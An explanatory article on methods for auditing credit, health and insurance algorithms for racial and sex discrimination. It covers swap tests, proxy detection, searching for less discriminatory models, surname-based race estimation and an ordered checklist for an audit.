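According to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, the real models also predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing patients' health at equal scores:

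average illness of Black patients with score s − average illness of White patients with score s

Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. If the score measured need equally well for both groups, this difference would be about zero at every score. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that correcting the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

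This test needs a second measure of what the decision is meant to assess, and that measure may also be biased. If doctors had underdiagnosed Black patients, a comparison of recorded diagnoses would have understated the gap. The size of the effect may also differ for other algorithms and medical centres. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledged that their findings came from one algorithm at one academic medical centre.

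Ceccon and colleagues propose a check for biased targets that doesn't need a second measure. It tests whether a model is worse at separating favourable from unfavourable outcomes for the disadvantaged group, which can happen when some of that group's records are wrong. The check responded when they deliberately switched recorded outcomes. It seems less suited to a target like cost, which a model can predict equally well for both groups even though cost understates one group's needs.

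### Changing only the protected attribute

An auditor who can query the model can run an identity-swap test, which changes only an applicant's recorded sex or ethnicity. It works even for small groups, because it doesn't depend on comparing group averages. If the model always gives the same answer to the same application, one changed decision is enough to show that it uses the attribute directly.

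The swap test misses proxies because it leaves them unchanged. *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning* (Begley, Schwedes and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment, similar to the one by Frye and colleagues, in which researchers retrained a model on the Adult records until it no longer depended on sex. The retrained model would pass any swap test for sex, but the gap between men's and women's rates of favourable predictions fell only from 19.3 to 18.4 percentage points.

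Swap tests can also raise false alarms about people who don't exist. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) uses a simplified version of the German credit records in which every single person who borrowed to buy a car was a man. If an auditor changes the sex of one of these men, the resulting applicant matches no one in the data. A model might reject this invented woman, and so fail the test, without treating any real woman differently.

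Sonna and Grastien prove that whenever some inputs reveal the protected attribute, two models can make identical decisions about every real person even though one passes the swap test and the other fails. An auditor could try to create realistic applicants by changing the proxies along with the attribute. But the auditor would then have to decide which other facts would be different if the applicant were a woman, and a lender could dispute each choice.

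### Testing for proxies

An auditor with group labels can measure how well the inputs act as proxies for group membership by training a second model to predict it from all the inputs together, as Ceccon and colleagues did. They also removed the inputs most strongly correlated with the protected attribute, one at a time. As the remaining inputs became worse at predicting group membership, biased training records widened the gap in true positive rates between groups by less.

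A high score on this test shows that the inputs contain information about group, but the model may not use that information. The earlier definition of a proxy therefore also requires that the suspect part of the model influence its output. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) adds that this part must predict group and group must predict it. Without this condition, the test would flag almost any model with many inputs, because inputs together can usually predict group.

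They illustrate this with a bank that serves two mostly White postcodes and two mostly Black ones. If the bank lends in one mostly White postcode and one mostly Black one, an applicant's postcode still predicts their race, but whether the bank approves that postcode doesn't. The bank therefore uses postcode, which could reveal race, without using it as a proxy for race.

In another of their examples, the bank hides its use of race by also offering loans to people who probably don't want one. In a simple version, it makes offers to keen applicants in the White postcodes and reluctant applicants in the Black ones. If half of each group is keen, both groups receive offers at the same rate, so comparing offer rates doesn't reveal the unfairness. An auditor could find it by comparing only keen applicants or by counting the loans people accept, but only if they thought to run those tests. Someone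 with the model's code could find the step that sorts postcodes by race.

This method of detecting proxy use requires access to the model's code, so most outside auditors can't use it without the owner's help. The code is necessary because, as Datta and colleagues prove, no definition of proxy use based only on a model's inputs and outputs can satisfy a set of reasonable requirements.

Lenders need a practical way to screen hundreds of inputs. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), an interview study of US fair-lending programmes, found that institutions often keep "green and yellow and red lists for variables". Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a consistent rule for making such lists. The auditor divides an input into bands or categories and finds the one with the largest share of people from the protected group. The input counts as a proxy if that share reaches a threshold:

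T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of all the records. B, the required strength of evidence, is how many times more common the band must be among group members than among everyone else. If the group makes up 20% of the records and B is 19, the threshold is 83%.

The test can detect small pockets of information that average measures miss. Sharma created artificial inputs for a group that made up 20% of the records. These are the results for the strongest associations tested:

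| How the input reveals group | Largest share in any band or category | Correlation with group | Ranking score (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steadily, across its whole range | 95% | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| In one band only | 91% | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| Through a value that 1% of people have | 92% | 0.19 | 0.51 |

Small bands also produce false alarms, because the test looks for the highest share in any band. Sharma suggests using the lower end of an interval around the share instead of the share. If nine of ten people in a band belong to the group, the share is 90% but the lower end is about 67%, so the input passes at a threshold of 83%. If 90 of 100 people do, the lower end is about 84%, so the input fails.

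The result depends heavily on B, which Sharma leaves to the organisation. In census data from California, people whose race was recorded as "some other race" made up 11.7% of the total and at least 29% of those without a high-school diploma. With B set to 3, the threshold is 28%, so education counts as a proxy for this group. With B set to 19, the threshold is 72% and education passes. A lender that chose B after seeing the results could therefore clear any input it wanted to keep. Sharma works for Upstart, an online lender that funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods.

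The test can also miss inputs that cause large disparities. In the earlier lending example, group B made up half of all applicants and 80% of those in postcode Z. The postcode is four times as common in group B as in group A, so it passes at a threshold of 19, even though using it cut group B's approval rate to 67% of group A's. The two matching inputs in another earlier example would pass at any useful threshold, because neither reveals anything about group by itself. Sharma acknowledges that the test misses sets of inputs that reveal group together, and recommends also using outcome tests.

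### Searching for a fairer model

Even if a lender has a good reason for every input, it may be able to reduce a disparity without losing accuracy. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains that under US disparate-impact law, after a firm has justified its practice, the plaintiff can still point to an alternative that would serve the firm's goals equally well with less impact on the protected group. Equally accurate models can select different people, so a firm can train many models and choose the one with the smallest disparity.

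The firm can't keep training models forever. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, propose that it stop when:

expected reduction in the disparity from one more model ≤ cost of training a model / value of reducing the disparity by one unit

If training another model costs $500 and the lender values each percentage-point reduction in the gap at $50,000, it should stop once the expected reduction from another model is 0.01 points or less. The lender doesn't know the expected reduction, so the paper's method calculates an upper limit on it from the models trained so far. The lender could show this limit to a court as evidence that it had searched long enough.

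In tests on credit and housing data, after about 60 models, each additional one typically reduced the disparity by only hundredths of a percent. For several combinations of dataset and model type, the gains were tiny after fewer than ten models. Small gains are expected if each model is an independent draw, because a new one then has only a 1 in 61 chance of beating the previous 60. The smallest measured disparity may also be partly due to chance in the test data, so the lender should check that model on new cases.

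This evidence covers only the training procedure that the firm repeated. Repeatedly retraining a model on health care costs wouldn't fix the problem Obermeyer and colleagues found. Methods that penalise disparities during training can also reduce them much more than random retraining does. In Begley and colleagues' tests on the Adult records, one such method reduced the gap from 10 percentage points to 1, while accuracy fell from 84.7% to 83.2%.

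There is no settled legal answer to whether a slightly less accurate model serves the firm's goals "equally well". Hays and colleagues note that the US housing department stressed in 2020 that firms needn't accept "materially greater costs", but said in 2023 that some additional cost would not rule out an alternative.

### When nobody has recorded people's groups

In the EU, Article 4a of the AI Act now gives companies a limited way to use real data on ethnicity for these tests. US lenders generally can't ask applicants for their race except for mortgages, where the law requires them to record it. Auditors therefore often estimate race from people's surnames and addresses, using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG):

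P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) / sum of the same product over all races

Suppose there are only two groups, and 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are White. If 0.2% of all Black people and 0.05% of all White people live in the applicant's area, the probability that the applicant is Black is 0.4 × 0.002 / (0.4 × 0.002 + 0.6 × 0.0005), or 73%.

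US regulators used estimated race in a series of car-loan cases that began with Ally Bank in 2013, and critics questioned whether the estimates were good enough to justify such serious penalties. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) tested a version of the estimation method that also uses first names on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. They assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code, and compared each group's premiums with those of White voters.

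| Group | Gap using self-reported race ($ a month) | Gap after mixing groups through errors | Gap using estimated race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |
| Other | 2.53 | 1.33 | 2.93 |

The middle column shows how wrong labels shrink the measured disparity. Of the people the method labelled Black, 74% were Black and 22% were White. It also labelled about a third of Black voters White, and they made up 11% of the people it labelled White. Comparing these mixed groups makes Black and White voters look more alike than they are.

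Yet the final estimate for Black voters was 29% higher than the true gap, because the errors were related to where people lived. The method tends to assign people to the largest racial group in their area, so White residents of mostly Black areas were more likely to be labeled Black, and their premiums reflected the higher prices there. The estimate was still too high after the researchers accounted for age, sex and the area's income, poverty and unemployment.

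Xin and colleagues warn that this could create a false sign of unfairness, although the gaps in their data were real. The data may exaggerate the problem, since the premiums varied only with ZIP code, age and sex. A lender's decisions also depend on facts about each applicant, so errors related to location might matter less.

Proxy tests are also weaker when race is estimated. In Sharma's example, a group makes up half of the records and 95% of one band, but its estimated share of the band is only 86%. Sharma proposes lowering the threshold, which works only if the estimation errors are unrelated to the input. This fails for postcode, because the auditor would use addresses to estimate race and then test whether addresses reveal race.

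An auditor can measure the errors on a sample of people who report their own race. Xin and colleagues also mention methods that give a range of disparities compatible with the data, and trusted third parties that hold people's real group data and run the tests without showing it to the company. Using a third party seems best when available, because it avoids the guesswork.

### Explaining a disparity after finding it

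Once an auditor has measured a disparity, Begley and colleagues' method can divide it among the inputs. It replaces each person's score f(x) with:

f(x) / P(A) for members of group A, and −f(x) / P(B) for members of group B

P(A) and P(B) are the groups' shares of the population, so these values average to the difference between the groups' average scores. The method then calculates Shapley values for the new quantity. As with SHAP values averaged by group, the parts add up to the gap. But this method can also divide gaps in error rates, or gaps that remain among people who share a characteristic the auditor thinks justifies different treatment.

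When Begley and colleagues retrained their model to ignore sex, sex's contribution to the gap fell to zero, while the contributions of marital status and relationship rose. A model's owner could therefore hide the role of sex in the breakdown, but couldn't reduce the total gap without making the groups' predictions more equal.

The breakdown was more informative for a model corrected to give men and women similar rates of favourable predictions. It showed that the model did this by using sex and relationship to offset the effects of marital status and other inputs. An outcome test would show only the nearly equal rates, but a lawyer would also want to know that the model reached them partly by using sex directly, which may itself be unlawful.

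Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, address a different question, which is whether a model has made an input into a proxy. In their example, loan officers set interest rates using salary x₁ and race z, but not neighbourhood x₂:

rate = β₀ − x₁ − z

Suppose a developer trains a model on these decisions but leaves out race. If race is unrelated to salary and has a correlation of r with neighbourhood, the model learns:

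rate = β₀ − x₁ − r·x₂

Neighbourhood had no effect on the original decisions, but the model now uses it as a proxy for race. Grabowicz and colleagues call this induced discrimination, in contrast to the officers' direct discrimination. An auditor with the training data can look for it by training one model with race and one without, then comparing how much each input influences the two models. If an input correlated with race has more influence in the model without race, it is probably acting partly as a proxy for race.

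Their remedy is to train the model with race and then average its predictions over the racial mix of the whole population, so that an applicant's own race has no effect:

final score(x) = Σ P(z) × f(x, z)

In the example, this removes z without giving neighbourhood any weight. On three real datasets, the inputs most correlated with the protected attribute kept roughly their original influence. But most of the fairness methods that Grabowicz and colleagues tested for comparison produced smaller gaps between groups. Their own method leaves larger gaps because it is designed to preserve the influence of legitimate inputs, even when disparities result.

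The method can't determine whether an input's original influence was fair. If the loan officers had discriminated by neighbourhood instead of race, the model trained with race would learn to use neighbourhood too, and averaging over race would leave that unchanged. If discrimination had already lowered some applicants' salaries, the developer would have to correct the salaries first. Someone who knows how the records came about has to identify these problems.

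Sonna and Grastien try to explain proxy discrimination in individual decisions. They look for a minimal set of facts that guarantees the decision, whatever the applicant's other details. In their example, the model classifies a man called Yahya as a good credit risk because of his age, his savings, the length of his last loan, his being single and his wanting to buy a car. The explanation doesn't mention sex, but in these records only men were both single and borrowing for a car, so it can apply only to men. Sonna and Grastien therefore count the explanation as a factor of proxy discrimination.

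They don't conclude that the decision was unfair. A woman with the same age, savings and loan length who wasn't single would also count as a good risk, and they treat her situation as equivalent to Yahya's. This result depends on which facts are treated as equivalent for men and women, and people may reasonably disagree about that.

So far, the method has been demonstrated only on ten yes-or-no inputs and a very simple neural network. It may not work well on larger datasets, because it requires a rule without exceptions. If even one woman had borrowed to buy a car, the explanation would no longer apply only to men, even though almost everyone it covered would still be male.

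### An order of work for an audit

An auditor could begin with the tests that need the least access and cost the least:

1. Choose the groups, the measure of disparity and the size of gap that matters before seeing any results. Use people's own reports of their group where the law allows it, and give a range if the group data are estimates.
2. Compare decisions between groups, with confidence intervals, and include combinations such as women from one ethnic group.
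3. Compare errors, then compare people with equal scores on a second measure of what the decision is supposed to be about.
4. Swap the protected attribute if the model takes it as an input or could read it in free text.
5. If there is a disparity, use proxy tests and explanations to find likely causes. Change each suspected part of the model and measure the disparity again, because an input's large share of the gap doesn't prove that removing it would help.
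6. Ask the owner to justify what remains, and search for an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity, including models with different inputs or targets.
7. Repeat the outcome tests on the corrected model, first on new data and then on live decisions. In Amsterdam, the city's correction looked successful in testing, but the bias reversed in the live pilot.
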